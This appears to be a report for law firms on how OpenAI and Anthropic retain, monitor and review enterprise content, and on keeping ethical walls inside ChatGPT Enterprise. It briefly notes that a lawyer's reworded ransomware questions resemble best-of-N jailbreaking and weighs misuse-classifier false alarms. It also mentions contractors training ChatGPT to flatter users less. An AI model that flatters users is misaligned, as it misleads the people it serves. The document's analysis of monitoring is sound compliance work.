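Anthropic's Access Transparency feature reports each viewing to eligible customers who ask for it. The sample entry gives the time, the message viewed, the reviewer's department and the reason, but leaves the reviewer's email address blank. A firm could therefore tell a client which message a member of the safeguards team opened and when. OpenAI's guide describes no similar record for content that OpenAI staff read under Safety Retention.

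Anthropic said that it wanted to be conservative with a much more capable class of model, and that it could not find the most sophisticated misuse by analysing each request and immediately discarding it. Human reviewers can also confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

Many customers objected. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* describes reports that Microsoft had effectively restricted internal use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms. It also mentions that Anthropic could hold flagged content for two years. For lawyers, that would be worse than the 30-day rule, because the files most likely to be flagged include some of their most sensitive.

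OpenAI argued in August that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted PSP with the 30-day rule, though the contrast did not last long.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitored content in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including some in law. Many had told the company that any human reviewing a flag had to be on their own staff, and Anthropic cites privileged legal material as one reason.

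Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta by 24 November. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. Pogorelec adds that staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners cannot review the content. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic. EFS did not yet support Microsoft's platform.

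A firm can still misconfigure EFS. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one. A firm that moved its logs into its own account but forgot to turn on automated review could wrongly assume that Anthropic's staff can't read them.

While customers wait for EFS, Anthropic lets eligible ones use its Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. This arrangement is temporary, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, with no stated notice period. On this point OpenAI is better for a firm because it promises written notice, though it sets no minimum notice period.

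PSP and EFS are now very similar. Both rely on automated analysis of content that the customer stores, and leave the customer to investigate. With either one, a customer cannot tell from a settings page what the provider's monitoring software does with text while analysing it. They differ mainly in their fallback terms. Under Anthropic's default for covered models, a reviewer may read flagged content from any customer. OpenAI's Safety Retention allows similar reading, but only after OpenAI has singled out a customer and given notice.

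### A defence file that looks like an attack

Suppose the firm also defends a programmer accused of writing the ransomware that shut down a hospital. The prosecution has handed over the program's source code, the ransom notes, a list of stolen passwords and months of chat messages. The programmer says that the original program was an ordinary backup tool and that someone else turned it into ransomware.

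To test that account, the defence lawyer needs to understand the attack. She asks the model what each part of the code does, which security flaw let it spread, and whether the original tool could have locked the hospital's files without the later changes. She rewords her questions several times because the answers are hard to follow. Over two weeks her team sends 60 requests.

Together, the requests look a lot like those of somebody learning to build ransomware, and the rewording looks a little like best-of-N jailbreaking. She can tell the model that the work is for a criminal trial, but an attacker could say the same. A lawyer advising a company after a data breach has a similar problem, because the incident files may contain leaked passwords, and EFS checks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

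False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones at a law firm even if the classifier is good. Suppose a firm has 20,000 sessions a month, and one of them is a thief using a stolen login. A classifier that catches the thief and wrongly flags one legitimate session in 1,000 would produce about 21 alerts, 20 of them false. These figures are invented, and neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement gives an error rate. The criminal and cybersecurity teams would get most of the false alarms, while the merger team might never see one.

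Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI would see something like a serious alert in a cyber category, but its staff could not open the file and discover that the malware was a court exhibit. This protects the defence strategy but rules out the quickest way to clear the lawyer, and OpenAI might restrict the account before the firm has explained itself. The firm would receive the full alert and could check it within minutes if the person checking had permission to see the matter. An outside security contractor who watches the firm's alerts overnight probably would not have that permission.

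If the firm wanted to appeal, it would have to decide what to disclose. Sending the lawyer's prompts would resolve the appeal, but it would also reveal which weaknesses in the prosecution's case she is exploring. It would be better to send the public charging document, which shows why the firm has ransomware in its files without revealing anything about the defence. The lawyer should still get the client's agreement before linking the document to an alert.

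Private Retention would ordinarily keep OpenAI's staff from seeing the file, but would leave a copy on OpenAI's systems. This is especially concerning in a criminal case, because the opponent is the state, which may be able to use legal process against a company that holds evidence. Safety Retention is the worst fit because it lets OpenAI's staff read the content that a classifier has flagged, which would include the ransomware file. If the firm received notice of Safety Retention, it should take the defence team off that model immediately, even if the merger team kept using it.

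Under Anthropic's ordinary 30-day rule, a human reviewer would be more likely to clear the lawyer quickly, but that reviewer would be a stranger reading part of her defence. Most defence lawyers would be worse off with this tradeoff, because a provider can restore an account it suspended by mistake but can't make a reviewer forget a trial strategy. EFS, like PSP, avoids the tradeoff by sending the flag to the firm's own reviewer.

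Appeals may not be a dependable remedy either. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3 per cent. Those figures cover all kinds of users, and most of the bans may well have been correct, so they are weak evidence of how a law firm with an account manager would fare. Still, a firm with a filing deadline should not count on winning an appeal in time.

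The firm can do more before an alert than after one. It can tell OpenAI in general terms that some of its lawyers handle malware and stolen data for court cases, and agree on whom each side will contact about an alert. It can remove working passwords from exhibits before uploading them. For some questions, an expert's written description of the ransomware may work as well as the code. If the lawyer needs a model to examine the code itself, the firm could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. That model would probably be weaker than GPT-6 Astra, but no provider would monitor the requests or be able to suspend the account during a trial.

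## Who outside the firm can read ChatGPT Enterprise conversations

When the associate uploaded the bidder's board paper to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI stored a copy. Zero data retention doesn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, and most lawyers want their chats saved so they can go back to a draft the next day. While the copy exists, its secrecy depends on who OpenAI lets open it and who can force OpenAI to hand it over.

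### What OpenAI stores, and for how long

By default, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise chats indefinitely. Workspace owners can set a limit, but OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) gives 90 days as the minimum. A lawyer can delete a chat sooner. It disappears from the account immediately, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase it permanently.

If the firm chose a 90-day retention period, and the associate uploaded the board paper on 1 October and never deleted the chat, it would stay in the account until 30 December. It could stay on OpenAI's systems until about 29 January, by which time the bid may well have succeeded or failed.

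Files follow their own rules, which OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets out:

| Item | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved or archived chat | Until the user deletes it or the workspace's retention policy removes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| File saved to Library or Space, where users keep files separately from chats | As long as the workspace's policy allows or until someone deletes it, then up to 30 days in backups |
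| File uploaded to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for one task | Until someone deletes the GPT, then up to 30 days |
| File added to a project | Until someone deletes the file or project, or the policy removes it, then up to 30 days |
| Some files not saved to Library | 48 hours, unless another period applies |

An associate who deletes the chat about the offer letter may therefore leave the board paper itself in the Library.

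OpenAI can keep deleted chats for longer than 30 days if security or legal obligations require it. It can also keep chats that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the user's account. Removing names would do little to protect the bidder, because a rival could use a paper that gives a ceiling of $40 a share for a particular manufacturer without knowing who wrote it. The help page covers every type of account, and OpenAI doesn't specify there whether it de-identifies Enterprise chats, so a firm should ask.

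OpenAI may have widened these exceptions in 2026. The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats* compares two versions of the enterprise privacy terms. The newer version also allows OpenAI to keep deleted conversations when "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". ConductAtlas dates the change to 28 May 2026.

The change may affect only ChatGPT Business, a separate plan with its own terms. The older wording let each user control retention, but OpenAI's Enterprise terms already gave that control to administrators, according to a passage quoted in *How to configure data retention time for enterprise chatGPT API?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A firm with a criminal practice should find out which wording applies to it, because its files mention many people who may harm third parties.

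### Who at OpenAI may read the chats

OpenAI may run any business data through automated classifiers. Under its July 2026 terms, as summarised by ConductAtlas, only authorised employees may open customer conversations, and only for listed purposes. Earlier editions of OpenAI's enterprise privacy page listed three purposes for ChatGPT Enterprise: resolving incidents, recovering a user's conversations with the customer's explicit permission, and complying with the law. A firm should check that its current terms list the same three.

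API customers without zero retention get weaker protection than ChatGPT Enterprise customers. According to the wording ConductAtlas quotes, OpenAI employees may access stored API data to provide engineering support, investigate possible abuse and comply with the law, and specialised outside contractors also have access. OpenAI publishes the terms for both products on one page, so a firm could easily quote the wrong ones to a client.

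### What "excluded from human review by default" adds

Riley reported that OpenAI excludes eligible law firms' ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review by default. It is unclear how much this changes, since OpenAI's staff could already read Enterprise chats only in a few situations. OpenAI may have removed some of those situations for law firms, or it may have described its ordinary Enterprise terms in language that lawyers would notice. The second seems more likely, because OpenAI also seems to have carried over its existing zero-retention option to the legal product. If the terms are unchanged, an engineer fixing a fault could still open the board paper.

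Four things could change that default, and OpenAI's published terms deal with them unevenly.

OpenAI's terms allow it to disclose conversations when the law requires it, and no contract could override a valid court order. A firm still needs to find out whether OpenAI would warn it first. With a few days' notice, the firm could ask the court to block or narrow the order before anyone reads the chats.

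**Support requests.** The earlier wording of the terms required OpenAI to get explicit permission before recovering a lost conversation, but not before resolving an incident. It also didn't specify who could give permission. An associate who urgently needs a lost draft will probably agree to whatever the support desk asks, so the firm may want to reserve that decision for a named administrator.

**Flagged content** is the biggest gap in confidentiality. OpenAI uses software to detect ChatGPT conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and its staff can review them, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. If the reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to someone else, OpenAI may contact the police. In one Florida case, it contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend.

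That seems a good outcome. But a lawyer defending someone accused of sending threats could trigger the same software by pasting the threats into ChatGPT, just as the ransomware exhibits could. A reviewer would then decide whether to call the police, a decision the rules of conduct normally leave to the lawyer. TechSpot's report does not distinguish Enterprise accounts from personal ones, and OpenAI's arrangements for automated safety checks and Safety Retention are API controls, so neither establishes whether this review covers Enterprise conversations.

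**Opting in.** OpenAI does not use Enterprise content for "training or improving our models" unless the customer explicitly opts in, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. OpenAI doesn't say there whether opting in would also end the exclusion from human review. It probably would for whatever the firm shared, since OpenAI has people read chats partly to improve its models. A firm should ask who can opt in on its behalf, and whether a lawyer who clicks the thumbs-down button under a bad answer has opted in for that conversation.

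A firm with enough bargaining power could replace "by default" with a contract term, such as one barring OpenAI's employees and contractors from reading the firm's content unless the law requires it or a named person at the firm gives written approval for access to a particular conversation. OpenAI might refuse to give up safety review, but the firm would then know that flagged content is an exception and could keep its criminal case files elsewhere.

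### The lawsuit over consumer chats

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over outside reviewers on 16 September 2026, the day before OpenAI launched Astra for Law. They allege that OpenAI lacked consent and misled them about how private their conversations were, Law360 reported.

Two days before the lawsuit, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes as part of whole conversations. The report drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, partly to train it to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

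OpenAI responded to that reporting by saying it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. The contractors do not see usernames. The lawsuit is called "proposed" because the two users want to represent a larger group and need a judge's permission. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of OpenAI's answer in court or of any ruling.

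The allegations about consent may be hard to prove, but OpenAI's own statements confirm that people read some consumer chats. In Europe, the dispute may instead centre on the duty to inform users. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points out that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company collecting the data.

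None of this is good evidence about ChatGPT Enterprise, because the contractors read consumer chats to improve the models, and OpenAI has promised not to use Enterprise content for that purpose without an opt-in. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes the work as model evaluation, or judging a model's answers. A promise that covered only training might still allow this, since a company can evaluate a model without training it on the chats. OpenAI's phrase "training or improving" is broad enough to cover evaluation, so a firm should try to get both words into its contract.

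The consumer practice matters to a law firm if its lawyers use their own accounts. If an associate pastes the board paper into a personal ChatGPT account, it is covered by consumer terms instead of the firm's Enterprise contract, and a contractor could end up reading it. OpenAI might remove the bidder's name and the associate's email address, but the contractor would still see the price.

### The New York Times preservation order

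A court can override a deletion setting, even for people who aren't involved in the lawsuit. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence, and they worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the chats that showed this.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who did not have zero retention. If one of those users deleted a chat, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI kept it. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI held the preserved data in a separate system that only a few of its legal and security staff could open, and did not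 automatically share it with the Times.

The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using zero-retention endpoints. OpenAI had Enterprise chats and could have preserved them, but Wang clarified at a hearing later in May that the order excluded them. OpenAI had no stored logs of zero-retention requests to preserve. A judge in another case could order OpenAI to preserve Enterprise chats, particularly if the dispute concerned an Enterprise customer.

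OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. The company returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside, which could include chats that consumers deleted in June 2025.

The parties also fought over which chats the publishers' lawyers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant results, arguing that almost none of the conversations related to the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and produce the whole sample under a court order restricting who could see it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

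The sample did not include business customers' conversations, but it shows the risk of relying on ordinary retention. All of the sampled chats were older than the preservation order, so OpenAI had stored them in the normal course of running ChatGPT. The people who wrote them were not parties to the lawsuit, and what they had typed remained after their names were removed.

### A promise not to look and nothing to hand over

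OpenAI says that under zero data retention, customer content is "not available to OpenAI personnel for review" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). In ChatGPT Enterprise, the content is available to OpenAI's staff, but the company promises that they normally won't look at it. That promise doesn't restrict judges, prosecutors or hackers.

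Suppose the bid succeeds at $34 a share. The manufacturer's former shareholders discover that the bidder would have paid $40 and sue, alleging that the bidder misled them. They learn that the bidder's lawyers used ChatGPT and serve OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, seeking the associate's chats. OpenAI still has the chats, even if no employee has ever opened them. The firm could object that they are privileged, but if that objection failed, OpenAI could have to hand them over.

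If the associate had instead used a tool that sent the paper to an eligible API endpoint under zero data retention, then once any short-lived storage had expired, OpenAI could answer that it had no copy of the exchange. The shareholders could still demand the copies that the firm and the bidder held.

Anyone seeking ChatGPT conversations would probably start with the user's own records. In a teenager's 2023 lawsuit against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot. Police often find chats on a suspect's phone and don't need to ask the AI company. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025. That was over four times as many as a year earlier, but tiny for a service with more than 900 million users. For most clients, a subpoena to OpenAI is a smaller risk than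 an ordinary demand for their own records.

A federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, may also protect the firm from some subpoenas. It generally stops companies that carry or store the public's communications from giving the contents to a private litigant who has only a subpoena. How far it covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. Even where it applies, a court can order the parties to a lawsuit to retrieve their own chats and hand them over. Prosecutors have stronger powers because they can obtain a search warrant.

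Zero retention also has limits, because it describes what OpenAI stores today, and a court could try to make OpenAI store more. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site sued by movie studios, to start preserving server data that existed only briefly in its computers' memory. A judge might hesitate to demand as much of OpenAI when it is not the defendant, as in a dispute between two of its customers. Even so, a firm should tell its client that OpenAI does not keep the exchange, rather than that no court could ever obtain it.

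OpenAI offers Enterprise Key Management, which lets customers control their encryption keys, for both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. In systems of this kind, the provider's software still uses the customer's keys to run the service, so the keys do not by themselves stop the provider from reading the content. If the firm withdrew its keys, OpenAI could no longer decrypt the data. But withdrawing them after a lawsuit has become likely could amount to destroying evidence, so the firm can't rely on this to avoid a subpoena.

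The simplest way to protect the most sensitive facts is not to upload them. The offer letter gives only the opening price of $32, so the associate could have asked Astra for Law to draft it without uploading the board paper.

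## Ethical walls, client instructions and audit records inside the firm

The associate uploaded the board paper to the same ChatGPT Enterprise workspace that the factory buyer's team uses. OpenAI's promises about retention and human review do not keep the two teams apart, so the ethical wall between them depends on the firm.

Some large firms now put everyone in one workspace. Willkie Farr & Gallagher announced a firm-wide rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise across its legal and business operations, according to Legal IT Insider's *Willkie Farr partners with OpenAI to develop proprietary AI platforms and solutions*.

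### How facts cross a wall without anyone opening a forbidden file

Firms built ethical walls long before they had AI. Intapp, which sells wall software, says in *What does AI governance have to do with your ethical wall programs?* that besides keeping files and staff apart, a wall creates an auditable record of the separation. Blockchain News reports that most of the 200 highest-earning US firms manage their walls through Intapp or through the document systems iManage and NetDocuments. Document systems control whether a lawyer may open a file, but an AI tool can pass on what the file contains even if the lawyer never opens it.

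Search is the most obvious way this could happen. Firms misfile documents, and in the past this often did little harm because nobody knew to look for them. A tool that searches by meaning can find a misfiled document from a vague question. If the associate also saved the board paper in a general folder for board materials, a lawyer on the factory buyer's team might ask what the manufacturer's owners are likely to do next and get an answer based on that paper, even though every permission worked as configured.

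Information carried over through ChatGPT's memory is harder to notice. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and draw on that user's earlier conversations. This matters most for people who work across the whole firm, such as tax specialists, financial analysts and night-shift document staff. Suppose an analyst builds the bidder's price model in ChatGPT and a month later checks a spreadsheet for the factory buyer. The firm should have kept her off one of the matters, but if it didn't, ChatGPT may work the bidder's assumptions into its answer even if she is careful not to mention the bid. Walther, who writes a guide to AI for Texas lawyers, wants lawyers to know "whether one matter can influence another" under their ChatGPT settings, but admits that this is a lot to ask of a busy lawyer.

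Firms also reuse their old work, which benefits clients. Sullivan & Cromwell's agreement analyser uses selected precedents to propose changes to a new deal, Riley reported. Suppose the bidder's draft agreement lets it walk away if the manufacturer sells its largest factory before closing, and somebody removes the names and saves the clause as a precedent. When the factory buyer's team asks for typical terms in this industry, the tool produces the clause, and a good lawyer could guess that another client is bidding for the whole company. A tool that reads every past document would include live deals, which someone selecting precedents by hand can leave out.

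An ethical wall that covers only the lawyers on each deal would miss the staff who write pitches, which often describe recent work. According to OpenAI, Gilbert + Tobin's marketing and business development teams use ChatGPT to combine earlier pitch materials into new ones, and the firm produces 400 to 500 pitches a year.

Agents could make all of this worse. Harvey wrote in March 2026 about agents that work on a legal task over long periods, keep context between sessions and have access to the firm's document systems. Blockchain News warned that an agent that receives confidential information on one matter and then moves to a matter on the other side of a conflict takes that information with it, and called this a clear violation of the ethics rules. The rules govern lawyers, and whether software's memory counts as a lawyer's knowledge appears to be untested, so that conclusion is too simple.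 But a lawyer who uses one client's confidential information against that client has an ethics problem even if the information came from an agent.

Speed also makes supervision harder. By the same report's figures, a junior associate reviews perhaps 50 documents a day, while an agent reviews hundreds in minutes, and the supervising partner sees only the results. Harvey and Intapp both sell products for managing this risk, so their warnings warrant some skepticism, but the mechanism they describe is still plausible.

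### What the conflict rules require

Under Rule 1.7 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer has a conflict between current clients if acting for one is directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's duties to someone else will materially limit the work. The firm's work for its two clients probably meets the second test, because the best advice to the factory buyer might be to do whatever delays the bid.

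The firm can still act for both if it meets four conditions:

- The lawyer reasonably believes they can represent each client competently and diligently.
- The law does not prohibit it.
- Neither client is asserting a claim against the other in the same proceeding.
- Each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Rule 1.10 generally extends one lawyer's conflict to every lawyer in the firm, so putting people in separate teams doesn't by itself cure a conflict between two current clients. A firm can use screening instead of client consent mainly when a lawyer joins from another firm and brings a conflict involving a former client from that firm. The new firm must screen the lawyer promptly, give them no share of the fee from the matter, and send the former client a written notice describing the screen. The former client can then ask the firm to certify that it has complied.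 States differ, and New York's version of the rule has no such exception.

Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from a matter through timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. The official comments suggest written undertakings, reminders, and blocking the lawyer's access to the firm's files, including electronic ones. Because adequacy depends on the circumstances, procedures that were adequate before may no longer be enough once a firm gives 2,000 people a tool for searching its documents.

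Both clients in the example made the wall a condition of their consent. If the 40-dollar figure reaches the factory buyer's team, the firm has breached its duty of confidentiality to the bidder and may have lost the consent that allowed it to act. It might have to drop one or both clients, and a court could disqualify it from any related lawsuit. The factory buyer's lawyers would also know something valuable to their client that they were not allowed to use.

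### What administrators can control in ChatGPT Enterprise

ChatGPT shows an ordinary chat only to the user who started it, unless that user shares it. So the factory buyer's team can't find the associate's conversation about the offer letter by searching the workspace. This default probably protects the ethical wall more than any setting an administrator can change.

Administrators also have identity and access controls, most of which apply to users, groups of users or the whole workspace.

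| Control | What it applies to | Use for an ethical wall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Each user | Staff sign in with the firm's own login, so the firm can cut off someone who leaves | Gives the same access whichever matter the user is working on |
| Automatic account provisioning | Users and groups | Copies accounts and group membership from the firm's staff directory | Repeats any mistake or delay in the directory |
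| Role-based access | Groups | Limits features such as agents or custom GPTs to certain people | A permitted feature works on all their matters |
| Customer-held encryption keys | The workspace | The firm can cut off access to stored content | Both teams' content is in the same workspace |
| Limits on models | The workspace or a group | Keeps unapproved models away from client work | Does not separate one client's facts from another's |
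| Limits on connectors, which link ChatGPT to other systems | The workspace or a group | Stops a team from searching a system it doesn't need | Depends on the permissions in the connected system |

None of these controls uses a matter number. A firm can approximate matter-level control by creating a group in its staff directory for each walled matter and sharing material only with that group. This is manageable for a few sensitive deals, but a firm that did it for 3,000 open matters would need 3,000 groups and would have to update them whenever a lawyer joined or left a team.

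Projects come closest to a matter-level control. A ChatGPT project keeps chats, files and instructions together, and its owner can share it with chosen colleagues. It can have its own memory, so its chats don't draw on the user's conversations elsewhere. But users manage projects themselves, and a project has no record of which lawyers the firm has screened, so an owner in a hurry might invite the wrong person. The firm should check how sharing and memory behave in its own workspace, because OpenAI changes its products and terms often. ConductAtlas recorded 26 changes at OpenAI in one 30-day period.

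### What OpenAI and Latham & Watkins are designing

A control that applied matter by matter would fill the gap, and the collaboration between OpenAI and Latham & Watkins may eventually produce one. The phrase "governance design" in Riley's report could mean either software or a model policy that firms would have to apply themselves.

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Latham appeared to have released a finished feature or published a specification or release date. OpenAI's November update covered benchmark results and wider access. A firm buying Astra for Law now should plan on having only the existing controls.

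Client instructions, which the collaboration also covers, would be harder to automate than permissions or walls. Large clients often send their law firms written guidelines, and these increasingly cover AI. Suppose the bidder allows AI but forbids meeting transcripts, another client forbids AI altogether, and a third allows it only if the data stays in the United States. An associate who works for all three needs Astra for Law for the bidder's matter, so the firm can't enforce the second client's ban by switching off her account. The software would have to identify the client each time she typed a question. Somebody would also have to turn each client's guidelines into rules the software could apply, and an instruction like "use AI only where appropriate" is too vague for that.

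For now, firms rely heavily on instructions to staff. Gilbert + Tobin holds information "subject to different client requirements", in OpenAI's words, and told staff what they could enter and how to review the output. It plans to extend access to Codex and to ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, only as it puts the necessary controls in place. That seems sensible, but guidance fails when a lawyer forgets which client has refused consent.

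Latham is a good choice of partner in one respect, because a firm of its size has to run many ethical walls. It is also one of the three main firms defending OpenAI in its copyright lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. That is not improper, but it means that another firm should not treat Latham's involvement as an independent audit, and should test any ethical-wall feature itself if one appears.

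### The two teams in one workspace

Suppose the firm creates separate groups for the bidder's team and the factory buyer's team, and gives each team its own shared project with separate memory. The firm's document system already blocks each team from the other's files, and the connector searches with the permissions of whoever is asking. A lawyer on the factory buyer's team who asks about the manufacturer should then get nothing from the bidder's files.

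People without permission to open the board paper can still see its contents, because uploading it to ChatGPT made a copy that isn't affected by permission changes in the document system. If the associate shares her chat with a colleague, he can see what the paper says even if the document system would have blocked him from opening it. Similarly, when an ethical wall goes up late, the firm can block a newly conflicted lawyer from the files within minutes but overlook the copies that lawyer uploaded last month.

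Custom GPTs spread copies further. Gilbert + Tobin built a custom GPT that imitates its chief executive, so that other executives can test ideas on it. The firm used approved examples of the chief executive's writing, priorities and feedback. Approval matters because everyone who uses a custom GPT may benefit from whatever went into it. For example, a well-meaning lawyer might build a takeover assistant, give it the bidder's offer letter as a model and share it with the whole corporate department, including both teams. Someone on the factory buyer's team could then learn about the bid without doing anything wrong, perhaps just by asking for a sample letter.

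The firm could reduce this risk by using role-based access to let only a small group publish custom GPTs to other users. It could also have someone check the source files against a list of live deals. This has to be a person who is allowed to know about every live deal, and most firms already have such people in the department that checks for conflicts.

That department creates its own weakness, because a conflict check works only if somebody can see both sides. Gilbert + Tobin used Codex to help build a tool for selected conflict and anti-money-laundering checks. Some of these checks had taken up to eight hours and now take minutes, and a person reviews and signs off each report. Such a tool may need to read information about clients on both sides of an ethical wall, so a firm should keep it away from fee-earning lawyers and limit what its reports reveal. For example, a report that reads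 "Conflict found, call the general counsel" is safer than one that describes a secret bid.

For the few deals on which a company's survival depends, it may be worth asking OpenAI for a second workspace and putting one team there. This would completely separate the chats, files, projects and custom GPTs, but it would be awkward for staff who serve both workspaces, and connectors in each could still reach the same document system.

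### A wall in the firm's own tool

The firm wants to build a data-room reviewer on the API. Because the firm would write the software itself, the reviewer, unlike ChatGPT Enterprise, could require a matter number with every question and check the number against the ethical wall before doing anything else.

A system is safer if it first checks which documents the user may read and then searches only those, because the model never receives passages from the others. Another design searches all of the firm's documents, sends the best passages to the model and instructs it not to mention anything the user may not see. The model may then reveal restricted text by accident or let it shape the answer.

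Permissions also go out of date. Suppose the tool copies them from the document system every midnight, and the firm puts up a wall at three in the afternoon. Until midnight, the tool would still search the files the firm had just restricted. Under the comments to Rule 1.0(k), a firm should set up a screen as soon as practical, so a nine-hour delay could be hard to defend when a live check would have taken a fraction of a second. Intapp raises a similar concern about agents, which can query several systems at once before a change to the wall has reached all of them.

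Legaltech Monitor reports that NetDocuments has announced a "context graph" that maps the relationships among a firm's matters, documents, messages and people while preserving existing permissions and walls. If the existing permissions are wrong, the graph will preserve the mistake. A link between the bidder and the manufacturer would also reveal the bid even if nobody could open the documents behind it, so the firm should ask whether the graph hides links as well as files. Wisconsin Lawyer's *Closed Source, Open Liability* (2026) advises firms to evaluate their data organisation, vendor contracts and internal safeguards before they introduce AI.

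Firms can test a wall with little effort. Someone puts an invented fact in the bidder's files, such as a code name that appears nowhere else, and a tester with the factory buyer's permissions tries to get the tool to produce it. The tester should ask indirectly as well as by name, because a real leak would probably come from an indirect question. A failed test shows the firm exactly where to look for the fault, but a passed test doesn't prove that the wall is sound.

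### What the audit features record

When a client asks whether an ethical wall worked, the firm will need evidence. OpenAI provides much of it through the Compliance API, which lets a workspace owner export and act on the workspace's contents. In December 2025, OpenAI added the API to a broader Compliance Logs Platform, with new logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use.

| Record | What it covers | How long it lasts |
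|---|---|---|
| Workspace content | Time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, custom GPT settings, memories and the list of users | Chats follow the workspace's retention policy unless the user deletes them first |
| Admin audit log | What administrators did | The firm sets the period for the copies it exports |
| User authentication log | Sign-ins | As above |
| Codex usage log | Use of the coding agent | As above |
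| Meeting transcripts and summaries from record mode | What people said in recorded meetings | As long as the workspace's retention policy allows |

The content part of the interface is "state-based", meaning it returns what the workspace contains at the time of the request. If the associate deletes her chat before anyone exports it, the firm may be unable to retrieve it. The logs instead record events as they happen, in files that nobody can alter afterwards. A firm that wants long-term evidence should export both the content and the logs regularly, and ask OpenAI how long each log file remains available for download.

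These records help with specific questions about the wall. The content export includes memories, so the firm could check whether ChatGPT had saved anything about the bid in the financial analyst's account. The settings for custom GPTs could help trace the takeover assistant. The admin log could show who loosened a control and when. New entries appear within minutes, which is fast enough for the firm to investigate a leak the same day but not to stop a lawyer from reading the answer.

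An AI tool's records can also omit its access to confidential documents. Intapp describes an agent that pulls a confidential client profile while helping with due diligence, without the system logging the access. The firm should check whether its ChatGPT export lists the documents that a connector searched or only the question and the answer. If it lists only the question and answer, an auditor could see that a lawyer learned something about the bid but not where the information came from.

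According to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, the Compliance API captures transcripts from record mode, but its recordings endpoints leave out past meetings that users import into ChatGPT Meetings. A firm that searched only those endpoints could wrongly tell a client that it had found every transcript.

### Who can read the records

Workspace owners can use the Compliance API directly or connect an outside service to it, and either way someone gains access to both teams' conversations. An IT director who exports the whole workspace has the board paper and the factory buyer's strategy in one file. The director is unlikely to advise either client, and firms have always had IT staff who could open anything, but an export is easier to search and copy than thousands of separate accounts. The firm should include its workspace owners in the wall's written terms,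 keep their number small and log their exports.

Outside archives add another set of readers. Theta Lake, which sells such an archive, offers timelines and instant search across ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, along with summaries of trends and patterns in user behavior. These features help compliance officers, but anyone who read a weekly summary showing a burst of questions about one manufacturer from two different teams would also learn that something was happening there. The firm should therefore confirm that the archive can restrict searches by matter or team before sending it any client work.

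### How many records to keep

Firms need records so that partners can see what junior lawyers do with AI, which falls under the partners' general duty to supervise. Clients may also ask for proof that the firm followed their instructions. If the firm screened a lawyer under Rule 1.10, the former client can demand certificates of compliance, which are hard to sign honestly without evidence.

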